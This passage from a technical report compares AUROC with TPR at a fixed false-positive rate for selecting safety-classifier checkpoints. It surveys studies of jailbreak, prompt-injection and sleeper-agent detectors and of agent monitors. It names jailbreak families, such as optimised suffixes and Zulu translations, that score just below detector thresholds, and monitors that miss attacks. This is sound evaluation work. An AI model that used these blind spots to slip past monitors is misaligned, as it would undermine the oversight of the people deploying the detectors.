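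Four algorithms, run with different settings, produced 42 candidates per dataset. The k-nearest-neighbours method scores an item by its distance from the closest training items, and the local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around an item is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. An isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate an item from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data.

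For every pair of measures, they picked the candidate that was best by one and calculated how far it fell short on the other:

relative loss = (best value − value for the picked candidate) ÷ best value

The table gives the average loss when the user needs the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The experiment was repeated with some anomalies mixed into the training data, since real training data are seldom clean.

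| Measure used to pick | Clean training data | 1% anomalies | 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.4% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| AUC weighted by 1/FPR | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 5% FPR | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Partial AUC, 0 to 1% FPR | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 4.5% | 6.1% | 4.6% |

A loss of 2.4% is small. If the best candidate catches 60% of anomalies, the one picked catches about 58.6%. Picking by TPR at the wrong operating point lost more than picking by AUROC, except when 5% of the training data were anomalies. It also lost more in the other direction, when the user needed TPR at 5% FPR. Picking by TPR at 1% FPR then lost 2.2%, and picking by AUROC lost 1.0%. One likely reason is that on easy datasets many candidates catch nearly everything at 5% FPR, so their TPRs there are almost the same even when they differ a lot at 1%.

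Škvára and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that AUROC seems to be the worst measure for selecting models. With clean training data, selecting by TPR at 5% FPR did worse than selecting by AUROC when models were scored by TPR at 1% FPR, by either partial AUC, or by either precision measure. Their case for selecting by partial AUC is stronger. They had expected the version weighted by 1/FPR to be more versatile, and think it did worse because it gives most weight to the lowest FPRs, where the measured curve is noisiest.

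The choice of measure hardly affected which algorithm looked best overall. Across datasets, k-nearest neighbours had an average rank of 1.56 out of 4 by AUROC and 1.52 by TPR at 1% FPR, while the isolation forest averaged 3.55 and 3.64. The measure did affect which candidate looked best on a particular dataset, which is much closer to the problem of choosing a checkpoint.

### Adding the noise back

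Škvára and colleagues deliberately picked candidates on the test data, to keep noise out of the comparison and measure only the mismatch between the selection measure and the scoring measure. As a result, picking by TPR at 1% FPR has a loss of exactly zero when the user needs TPR at 1% FPR. The experiment can't show whether picking this way would still beat picking by AUROC on a separate validation set, where noise is the main argument against it.

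Their results do allow a rough estimate. They report Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of pairs of candidates that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR, τ averaged 0.65, so the two disagreed on about one pair in six. If the values are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation is

r = sin(πτ/2)

which gives 0.85. The sampling section had an example of 20 checkpoints, with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless validation items, in which AUROC was the better criterion if this correlation was above 0.80. A perfect choice there would gain 5.6 points of TPR over a random one. With a correlation of 0.85, picking by AUROC gains 2.7 points and picking by TPR at 1% FPR gains 2.6, which is effectively a draw. With 10,000 harmless items, TPR gains 3.5 points and AUROC only 2.9.

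This estimate assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent, and shared errors would favour TPR. The correlation comes from four quite different algorithms, and it may be higher or lower among checkpoints from one training run. Still, the estimate suggests that at a 1% target neither criterion has a large advantage on a small validation set, and that a developer can do more by collecting more harmless items than by switching criteria.

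### The wrong kind of anomaly

In the same study, Škvára and colleagues report a more worrying result about validation data. They trained a one-class support vector machine on one class of Cardiotocography, a medical dataset, and tested two settings on two other classes. The first setting had an AUROC of 0.87 on class 5 but 0.02 on class 8, where it ranked nearly all the anomalies below the normal items. The second had 0.74 on class 5 and 0.99 on class 8. A developer whose validation set contained only class 5 would have picked the first setting, which would fail badly if class 8 appeared in use.

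They repeated this on all the datasets with several classes, picking a candidate on one class of anomaly and scoring it on the others. When the user needed TPR at 5% FPR, picking by that measure on the wrong class lost 3.7% on average. In the main experiment, picking by AUROC on the right anomalies lost only 1.0%. Using the wrong anomalies seems to have caused a larger loss than using the wrong measure, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different sets of data.

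They also tried choosing the detector that draws the tightest boundary around the normal data at a given FPR, which requires no anomalies. This would have avoided the failure in the Cardiotocography example. On data compressed to two dimensions, the criterion did about as well as the others, but in full dimensions it lost 11.6% on TPR at 5% FPR because the volume inside the boundary is hard to estimate there. Probes read activations with thousands of dimensions, so this criterion is unlikely to help with safety classifiers.

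### Validation loss

Many developers choose checkpoints by validation loss rather than by TPR or AUROC, because the training code already computes it. The usual loss for classifiers is log loss, also called cross-entropy. Each item's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and log loss is the average over all items. If the classifier gives a harmful item a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the item's loss is 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2.

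Log loss changes smoothly and uses every item, so it jumps around less than a count of items above a threshold. But it also penalises differences in score that don't matter once the operator has set a threshold. Harmful items scored 0.01 and 0.0001 are both misses at any sensible threshold, yet the second adds twice as much to the loss. If training makes a classifier more confident without changing the order of its scores, log loss can rise while AUROC and TPR at fixed FPR stay the same.

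In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters to select by one measure and score by another when choosing among the epochs of a single training run. They trained small neural networks on 26 tabular datasets for 20,000 epochs each, and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image collections. They varied the training loss, the criterion for choosing a checkpoint on validation data, and the target metric for scoring it on test data. The target metrics were accuracy, macro-F1 (which combines precision and TPR into one number per class and averages over classes) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true labels).

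They measure the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test score and the best test score at any epoch, as a fraction of that best score. They report the 95th percentile of this gap, so one run in twenty did at least that badly. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the best of 20,000 test scores is partly luck.

When they kept every checkpoint and chose at the end, choosing by the target metric usually worked best. It gave the smallest gap, or tied for it, in 13 of the 18 combinations of target, training loss and data type. For tabular networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing by macro-F1 instead of validation cross-entropy cut the gap in macro-F1 from 31% to 17%. For image networks trained the same way, choosing by accuracy instead of validation cross-entropy cut the gap in accuracy from 18% to 2%.

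C-Loss, which limits how much any one item can contribute, did about as well as accuracy as a selection criterion on the images, with a gap of 1.6%. Cross-entropy therefore probably does worse because its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited, not simply because it is a loss.

These results favour choosing by the measure one cares about, and unlike those of Škvára and colleagues, they include the noise of a real validation set. They don't carry over directly to TPR at a low FPR, because the threshold for a 0.1% FPR depends on a handful of validation items, while accuracy depends on all of them. The study didn't cover AUROC or language models, and it didn't vary the size of the validation set separately from the dataset.

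### When the criterion also stops training

Developers often save compute with early stopping, which ends training once the criterion stops improving. Apicella and colleagues applied a common version to the same runs, stopping after 20 epochs without improvement and keeping the best checkpoint up to then. The table shows the 95th percentile of the gap for tabular networks trained with cross-entropy.

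| Target metric | Chosen by loss, all epochs | Chosen by target, all epochs | Chosen by loss, early stopping | Chosen by target, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Matthews correlation | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |

Selecting by the target metric worked better than selecting by validation cross-entropy in every row when all epochs were available, and worse in every row under early stopping. Across all 18 combinations, the target metric was best or equal best in 13 with all epochs available and best in 2 with early stopping. The worst case was image networks trained with C-Loss, where selecting by macro-F1 had a gap of 4% with all epochs available and 97% with early stopping.

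Under early stopping, the criterion must also detect slow progress. Accuracy is bad at this, while a loss registers much smaller changes. The smallest tabular datasets had about 1,000 items, which leaves about 135 for validation, so accuracy moves in steps of 0.7 percentage points. The network can improve for many epochs without changing any item's predicted class. The stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement, so 20 epochs of unchanged accuracy end a run that could have lasted 20,000.

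TPR at fixed FPR should have the same weakness. With 200 harmful items, it changes in steps of half a percentage point, and at a strict FPR it also jumps when a different harmless item sets the threshold. AUROC, computed on those items and 1,000 harmless ones, changes in steps of 1/200,000, so it would be a better signal for stopping. But a developer can also stop by the loss and then choose among the saved checkpoints by TPR, or skip early stopping altogether. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe for a fixed 1,000 epochs without early stopping and saw at most mild overfitting on validation data.

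### A criterion that invents a difference

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that the wrong criterion can also make a classifier with no real advantage look better than another. They studied probes that predict whether an image model has classified a picture correctly. Some use only the model's outputs, such as its confidence, and others also use its routing signals, which record how the model directed its computation. Researchers have taken the better results of probes that use routing signals as evidence that these signals carry extra information about errors.

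One experiment replaced the real labels with artificial ones generated from the model's confidence alone, so that routing couldn't add any information. It then compared probes, which were small neural networks, that were given the model's confidence with and without routing. The probes with routing still did better in 308 of 600 comparisons, because the software chose the checkpoint by accuracy on about 400 validation items, while the comparison scored the probes by log loss and a similar measure.

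They then trained each probe for 100 epochs and evaluated it at two checkpoints from the same run. Routing appeared to help in 50 of 120 comparisons when they used the most accurate checkpoint, but in none when they used the checkpoint with the lowest validation log loss. For the probe without routing, these two checkpoints came at epochs 18 and 56 on average, compared with epochs 37 and 42 for the probe with routing. The mismatch between the selection and scoring measures therefore mostly handicapped the probe without routing.

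Selecting by log loss did best here because the experiment also scored by log loss, so the result is no reason to prefer it when the aim is a high TPR at a fixed FPR. The result matters more for a developer who chooses checkpoints by AUROC and then compares two probe designs by TPR at 0.1% FPR. If AUROC happens to pick a checkpoint that does poorly at that FPR for the better design and one that does well for the other, the developer may drop the better design.

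The comparison was still poor at finding real differences after the false ones were removed. Liang and colleagues added a weak but real signal to the routing data in two test settings, and the comparison with log-loss selection failed to detect it in all 20 attempts in each setting.

### A hundred seeds of a Gemini probe

In the experiment closest to a safety developer's situation, Kramár and colleagues chose among 100 seeds of each probe design, for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They selected by expected loss rather than by TPR at a fixed FPR or AUROC. The loss was a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives. Each seed got the threshold that minimised its own error on validation data, so different seeds could run at different FPRs.

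The average gain over the median seed was 0.008 across the ten designs, but the median gain was only 0.003. Two designs that score a text by its most suspicious tokens account for about 70% of the total gain, because their results varied greatly from seed to seed. The table gives the test errors for five of the designs.

| Probe design | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
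| Attention over short windows (the authors' preferred probe) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Plain attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention over short windows, 20 heads, scored by maximum | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Linear, averaged over the text | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

For the last of these, selection did slightly worse than taking the median seed. Over all ten designs, selection gave only about a third of the improvement that choosing the best seed on the test data would have given.

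Some of the remaining gap is noise, and the size of the validation set gives a rough estimate of how much. The set had 8,283 short harmless prompts and 483 short attacks. (The paper also lists validation counts for long prompts and jailbreaks, but marks those sets as unused in validation.) In testing, a good probe flagged about 0.5% of short harmless prompts and missed about 9% of short attacks. At those rates, the validation error has a standard error of about 0.0014, most of it from the attacks. Even if the 100 seeds' errors were independent, this noise would account for at most about 0.0035 of the gap on average. Luck on the test data could add slightly more.

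Noise could therefore explain a gap of up to about 0.008 between the chosen seed and the best one, and probably less, since all the seeds scored the same items. The gap was 0.009 or less in six of the ten designs, so it may be mostly noise there. In the other four it was between 0.017 and 0.039, which is too large for noise to explain, even allowing for those designs' higher error rates.

Distribution shift probably explains the rest of the gap. None of the harmless validation prompts were about coding, while all the short harmless test prompts were. The test data also included prompts of up to a million tokens, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks. The chosen seed of the plain attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 14% of long ones. Two seeds can perform identically on short prompts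 but very differently on long ones, so no criterion computed only on short prompts can reliably tell them apart. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one. For the designs with large gaps, that would probably help more than switching to AUROC or to TPR at fixed FPR.

The weights also affected the ranking a good deal. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the plain attention probe came third among all the classifiers they tested, although it missed 92% of long attacks. Under the final weights it came ninth. They also tried hard cut-offs on FPR, but the results jumped whenever a probe crossed the limit, which they found too confusing. Scott's penalty was meant to soften this problem. Comparing by TPR at fixed FPR avoids that particular jump, because each seed's threshold moves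 until the seed meets the cap.

The same team used AlphaEvolve to automatically try about 2,500 probe designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. Noise made the search harder. The team believes that a large early improvement in validation error came from lucky seeds, and the designs improved less on test data than on validation data. Scoring each design on several seeds reduced the problem.

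### Checkpoints chosen on test data

Some researchers choose the checkpoint on the test set itself, which makes the result look better than it should. Two studies measured the size of this effect, and their estimates were very different.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine programs that detect intruders from records of how a computer's processes, files and network connections interact. Four of them used the test labels to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a set of models. To measure the effect of choosing checkpoints by test labels, they trained 40 copies of each of four configurations and saved seven checkpoints per copy. They calculated the highest share of attack campaigns found at each level of precision, then averaged over the levels. Choosing each copy's checkpoint by its test result instead of taking the last one raised the average from 0.28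 to 0.53 for one detector and from 0.42 to 0.76 for another.

They then checked whether one earlier epoch was better for all the copies. For each copy, they used the epoch that had done best on average for the other 39, and almost all of the advantage disappeared. The first detector's average fell to 0.26, below the result for the last checkpoint. So the gain came from picking a different epoch for each copy. They had no second set of attacks on the same computers, so they couldn't measure how much of the gain was luck. It could easily be a large part, because the measure depends heavily on the few highest-scoring items, as TPR at a strict FPR does.

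The audit also shows a weakness of choosing checkpoints by validation loss when the validation data are all harmless. Moon and colleagues compared a graph neural network with a simpler linear model. The graph network did much better when they chose checkpoints by the lowest loss on harmless data, but the two were close when they used the last checkpoint. For six of the ten copies of the linear model, the lowest loss was at the first saved checkpoint, after a single pass through the training data. Low loss on harmless data means that the model predicts normal behaviour well, but it is little indication of whether attacks will stand out from that behaviour.

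Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a much smaller effect for a jailbreak detector. They saved twelve checkpoints in the second phase of training and chose one by its average validation F1 over seven tasks. The best checkpoint on validation data and the best on test data differed by at most 0.019 in F1 on any task. Their main dataset had about 5,900 validation items, over half of them malicious, and F1 at an ordinary threshold depends on a large part of them. Choosing among twelve checkpoints is fairly safe under those conditions, but the result is weak evidence about cases where only a handful of harmless items determine the threshold.

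### The comparison still to make

None of these six experiments selects safety-classifier checkpoints once by TPR at a fixed FPR and once by AUROC, then compares the picks on fresh data. Škvára and colleagues compared the two measures directly, but on anomaly detectors and without validation noise. Kramár and colleagues used safety classifiers and separate validation data, but selected by only one criterion. They also report AUROC for the same designs on public datasets, where the best seed beat the median by 0.011 on average. Because the best seed was identified on the test data, 0.011 is the most that selecting a seed by AUROC could have gained on average.

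A similar experiment could answer the question without any new training. For each design, one would draw many small validation sets from the 8,283 harmless prompts and 483 attacks and pick a seed by each criterion on each draw. One would then set the seed's threshold on separate harmless prompts and record its TPR and realised FPR on the test set. Varying the size of the draws would show at what size AUROC stops being the better choice. The test set has 33,132 short harmless prompts and 918 short attacks, enough to measure the TPR of a checkpoint like A at 1% FPR with a standard error of about 1.8 points, and differences between seeds more precisely. Repeating the selection on a held-out part of the test data would show how much performance is lost to noise and how much to distribution shift.

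## Benchmarks of safety detectors: high AUROC with low detection

Several benchmarks report both AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR for the same safety detectors. Often, a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 misses at least half the attacks at the chosen FPR. This gap matters to anyone deploying the detector, but it is less useful for choosing a checkpoint, because the two measures can still rank the candidates in the same order.

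### Where the practice came from

Much of the current practice goes back to a privacy paper, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), on attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Earlier papers had mostly scored these attacks by average accuracy or AUROC, which can hide whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence. One simple attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was mainly useful for recognising records that were not in the training data.

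Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width on ordinary axes, while logarithmic axes give each tenfold range of FPR equal space. Carlini and colleagues accept a single low FPR for quickly comparing versions of an attack, but they also want researchers to publish the full curve.

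Only part of the reasoning about privacy attacks applies to safety classifiers. False positives are a serious problem in both fields. But an attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty, and guesses at random about everyone else, is a serious breach of privacy even though its AUROC is barely above 0.5, while a safety classifier that catches only one harmful item in a thousand is useless.

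The paper also introduced a new attack, LiRA, which succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks at low FPRs. It beat them on the older measures too, so someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the same winner. (*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds LiRA significantly less effective and reliable under realistic conditions than earlier work suggested.)

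The recommendation later came up in an AI alignment discussion of Anthropic's classifiers for detecting sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger is present. The classifiers had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%, and the differences between them were visible only in a close-up of the curves below 5% FPR. A critic asked for logarithmic plots and TPRs at 0.1% and 0.001% FPR, and the reply included both.

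### How much detection an AUROC implies

Some of the gap between the two numbers is simple arithmetic. If harmful and harmless scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC determines the whole ROC curve:

TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z)

As before, z is the threshold for the chosen FPR. This gives:

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
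| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 therefore misses half of all attacks at 1% FPR even if its ROC curve has an ordinary shape. Among detectors with curves of this shape, a higher AUROC always goes with a higher TPR, so the two criteria rank them the same way.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report results close to this pattern in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on six other datasets, where the mean AUROC was about 0.92. At 1% FPR, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, slightly more than the 36% or so that the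 formula gives for an AUROC of 0.92.

The two measures also ranked most of the methods alike. The probes beat a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and language models with a billion parameters on both. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge the stakes, which scored below the probes on AUROC but above them on TPR at 1% FPR. The best language model had a TPR of 55% at that FPR. These figures rest on few harmless items. The smallest test set had only 43, so a single false positive would put the FPR above 1%.

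McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter, at an FPR of 20% to 40%, and having a model that uses more compute check what they flag. AUROC is a better criterion for choosing that first filter than TPR at 1% FPR, because the filter's low threshold makes the order of the lower-scoring attacks matter.

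### Attack families that fall just below the threshold

Other detectors do much worse than their AUROC suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the model's safety training. MTK compares a prompt's position in the model's layers with the positions of known harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. They also tested a simple baseline that measures how improbable the text is.

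The tests used Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks came from twelve families, including prompts with optimised suffixes, translations into Zulu, role-play templates and persuasive rewordings. Most families had 500 prompts, but the smallest had 19. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real user prompts.

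The results depended heavily on which harmless data was used to set the threshold. With thresholds set on Dolly for a 5% FPR, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2, it detected 96.5% of attacks, averaged across attack families, with the Dolly threshold, but only 57% with a threshold set on ToxicChat. The results below all use thresholds set on ToxicChat.

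In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20% at the nominal 5% FPR. Under the normal formula, an AUROC of 0.85 would give a TPR of 43% at the same FPR. The table pairs families with similar AUROCs, all scored by MTK.

| Model and attack family | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
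| Llama-2, SAA (optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11% | 72% |
| Llama-2, TAP (rewritten by another model) | 0.944 | 80% | 73% |
| Llama-2, Zulu | 0.902 | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2, JailJudge (mixed jailbreaks) | 0.895 | 55% | 55% |
| Mistral, AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.925 | 11% | 65% |
| Mistral, JailJudge | 0.918 | 55% | 63% |

The formula works well for TAP and JailJudge but fails badly for the other families. On the SAA family, for example, an AUROC of 0.942 means that an average of 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. The SAA prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so their scores are similar and nearly all fall just below the threshold. When the realised FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK's TPR on this family rises from 11% to 100%.

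Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish operating-point failures from ranking failures, in which the detector doesn't score attacks well above harmless prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, meaning that on average it rated an attack as safer than 91% of harmless prompts. No reasonable threshold would fix that. SAA on Llama-2 is an operating-point failure, because the attacks outrank most harmless prompts but not enough of them to clear the threshold. A slightly looser cap on the false-positive rate would catch them. AUROC is low when the ranking fails but can be high despite an operating-point failure, while either failure can produce a low TPR at a fixed FPR.

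The experiment most relevant to choosing checkpoints varied MTK's random seed. Over 50 seeds on Mistral, average AUROC changed relatively little, while TPR on SAA ranged from 0 to 100%. TPR covered the same range when only the reference prompts changed and the test prompts stayed fixed. A developer comparing these versions by average AUROC could easily miss a complete failure on one family. The seeds released with MTK ranked first of the 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the released seed but only 30% with the median seed.

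Selecting by TPR is also unreliable when a whole family of harmful inputs scores near the threshold, because a small error in the threshold can decide whether the classifier catches all of them or none. A developer who finds such a family should check TPR over a range of FPRs around the target before using it to rank checkpoints.

### When the two numbers count different things

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports the most extreme gap between AUROC and detection. A monitor that reads an AI agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on attacks from AgentDojo, but caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

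The two numbers, however, are computed on different units. AUROC treats each of the agent's ten attempts at a task as a separate item, while the false-alarm limit applies to the whole task, so an alarm on any safe attempt counts against it. If attempts were independent, a 5% FPR per attempt would produce a false alarm on about 40% of tasks with ten safe attempts. Keeping that share at 5% would require an FPR of about 0.5% per attempt. A developer should therefore compute both criteria on the unit that triggers an intervention, whether that is a message, an attempt or a whole task.

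The small sample also makes the result uncertain. Even with no detections in 38 independent cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 8%. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the test as having insufficient support. On another agent benchmark, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting a threshold. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

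Gao also tested monitors that combined activations with the visible text. On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at the 5% budget. On a refusal-prediction dataset, it had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72%. Because the datasets differ, these figures can't be used to tell which monitor is better. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, however, one change lowered AUROC while making the monitor more useful at a 10% budget, so the two criteria conflicted, though this is only a single example.

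### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Two further studies tested detectors on data from sources absent from the detectors' training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in standard cross-validation, but its AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in cross-validation by detecting which dataset a prompt came from.

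This kind of validation can also mislead a developer about which model to use. In cross-validation, the best probes on four language models had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999, with Llama-3.1-8B last. On held-out datasets, their AUROCs ranged from 0.829 to 0.920, and Llama-3.1-8B came second. Switching to TPR at a low FPR wouldn't fix this, since a probe that recognises datasets can score high on that measure too.

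Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three existing detectors, each time setting the probe's threshold so that its FPR on harmless data matched the other detector's. Each cell gives the existing detector's TPR, followed by the probe's.

| FPR | Other detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Extraction of hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 37%, 46% | 49%, 20% | 37%, 21% | 100%, 12% |
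| 3.0% | LlamaGuard | 97%, 64% | 29%, 56% | 27%, 60% | 15%, 54% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 86%, 67% | 60%, 63% | 7%, 65% | 32%, 63% |

At matched FPRs, the probe caught far fewer jailbreaks than PromptGuard 2. It appeared far better at the default thresholds, where it caught 71% of jailbreaks, but its FPR there was 6.8%, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. Comparing detectors at their default thresholds can therefore rank them wrongly even when every TPR is accurate. Fomin gives no AUROCs for the existing detectors, so the table doesn't show whether AUROC would have ranked them differently.

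In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) report both measures. They trained 16 detectors on a few hundred prompts and tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three outside collections. The first collection mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second paired prompt injections with harmless prompts containing suspicious words such as "ignore", and the third was a larger, standard injection benchmark. The detectors ranged from simple word counts to fine-tuned versions of two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some combined RoBERTa's output with hand-written rules for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to disregard earlier instructions.

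Several detectors had a reasonable AUROC but a very low TPR at 1% FPR. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, meaning that a detector's scores don't match the real probability of an attack. They suggest testing temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can't raise TPR at a fixed FPR, which depends only on the order of the scores, because scaling leaves that order unchanged. The detector itself has to change so that fewer harmless prompts score above the attacks.

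### How often the best detector changes

The table uses results from Tehabsim and colleagues and from Akinrele and Gowda. For each of eight test settings, it shows which detector ranks first by AUROC, which ranks first by TPR, and how many points of TPR a developer would lose by choosing the detector with the highest AUROC. In the first four settings, both measures are averages over the twelve attack families.

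| Test setting | Best by AUROC | Best by TPR at 1% FPR | Best by TPR at 5% FPR | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, Llama-2 | Linear probe | Linear probe | Linear probe | 0 | 0 |
| Same, Llama-3 | MTK | Linear probe | MTK | 24.2 | 0 |
| Same, Mistral | MTK | Linear probe | MTK | 12.6 | 0 |
| Same, Vicuna | HiddenDetect | MTK | MTK | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Akinrele and Gowda, familiar sources | DeBERTa | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | 0 | 1.5 |
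| Same, harmful requests | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | RoBERTa with rules | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Same, hard negatives | Word counts | DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| Same, standard injection | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with rules | RoBERTa with rules | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The best detector changes in six of the eight settings at 1% FPR and in five at 5%. The average loss in detection is 7.8 points at 1% and only 1.4 points at 5%, so choosing the wrong detector can lower detection substantially at 1% but often has little effect at 5%.

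Comparing only the top-ranked detector under each metric exaggerates how much the rankings differ. Of the 40 pairs of detectors in the first four settings, AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR rank 10 differently, and AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR rank 4 differently. In the earlier comparison of anomaly detectors, AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR ranked about one pair in six differently.

The largest loss is on Llama-3, where MTK has a mean AUROC of 0.962 and the linear probe 0.938. At 1% FPR, the probe catches 42% of attacks and MTK 17%, averaged over all twelve families. The probe's mean AUROC is lower because it ranks SAA attacks poorly, with an AUROC of 0.586 on that family. Without SAA, the probe would be slightly ahead, at 0.970 to 0.966. Neither detector catches any SAA attacks at 1% FPR, so MTK's better ranking of them doesn't help the operator. Checkpoint A's lead over B in AUROC had a similar cause.

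Other reversals are less convincing. At a nominal 1% FPR on Vicuna, MTK's actual FPR was 2.0% and HiddenDetect's was 0.6%, so MTK may have caught more attacks only because its threshold was looser. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt some of the detectors, so they also warn against reading their results as a ranking. On the hard negatives, DeBERTa's 12-point lead over word counts, averaged over three training splits, is about the size of its standard error. Among the harmful requests, plain RoBERTa's lead in AUROC was 0.0001. The familiar-source test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allowed no false positives.

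As in the experiment on anomaly detectors, the losses don't include any further loss from selecting by a noisy measure. These detectors also aren't checkpoints of one classifier, whose ROC curves would probably cross less often. To choose checkpoints during fine-tuning, McKenzie and colleagues used validation loss and Akinrele and Gowda used macro-F1, rather than AUROC or true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

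RoBERTa with and without the rules comes closest to a pair of related checkpoints. Akinrele and Gowda kept RoBERTa fixed and added a small layer that combined its output with the rules. On the hard negatives, one version of this layer lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.76 but raised TPR from 11% to 28% at 1% FPR and from 35% to 44% at 5% FPR. The ROC curves of closely related classifiers can therefore cross, so that the one with the lower AUROC detects more attacks at an FPR an operator might use. On the standard injection benchmark, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.81, but TPR barely changed, rising by 1.8 points at 1% FPR and falling by 0.3 points at 5%.

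## Rules that use both measures

TPR at the target FPR measures what the operator wants, but it is noisier than AUROC, which measures something slightly different. An obvious compromise is to rank checkpoints by TPR and use AUROC to break ties.

Ties are common because TPR moves in steps of half a percentage point when there are 200 harmful items. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmless items, and 20 checkpoints are all as good as A at 1% FPR, with a correlation of 0.8 between the checkpoints' errors. About one time in six, two or more checkpoints share the highest measured TPR. About four times in five, the runner-up is within 2 percentage points of the leader, a difference of at most four harmful items.

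### The tie-break rule

The rule needs a margin c, which the developer fixes before looking at any results. The developer measures every checkpoint's TPR at the target FPR on the same validation set and finds the leader. Checkpoint i counts as tied with the leader if

TPR of leader − TPR of i ≤ c × SE(i)

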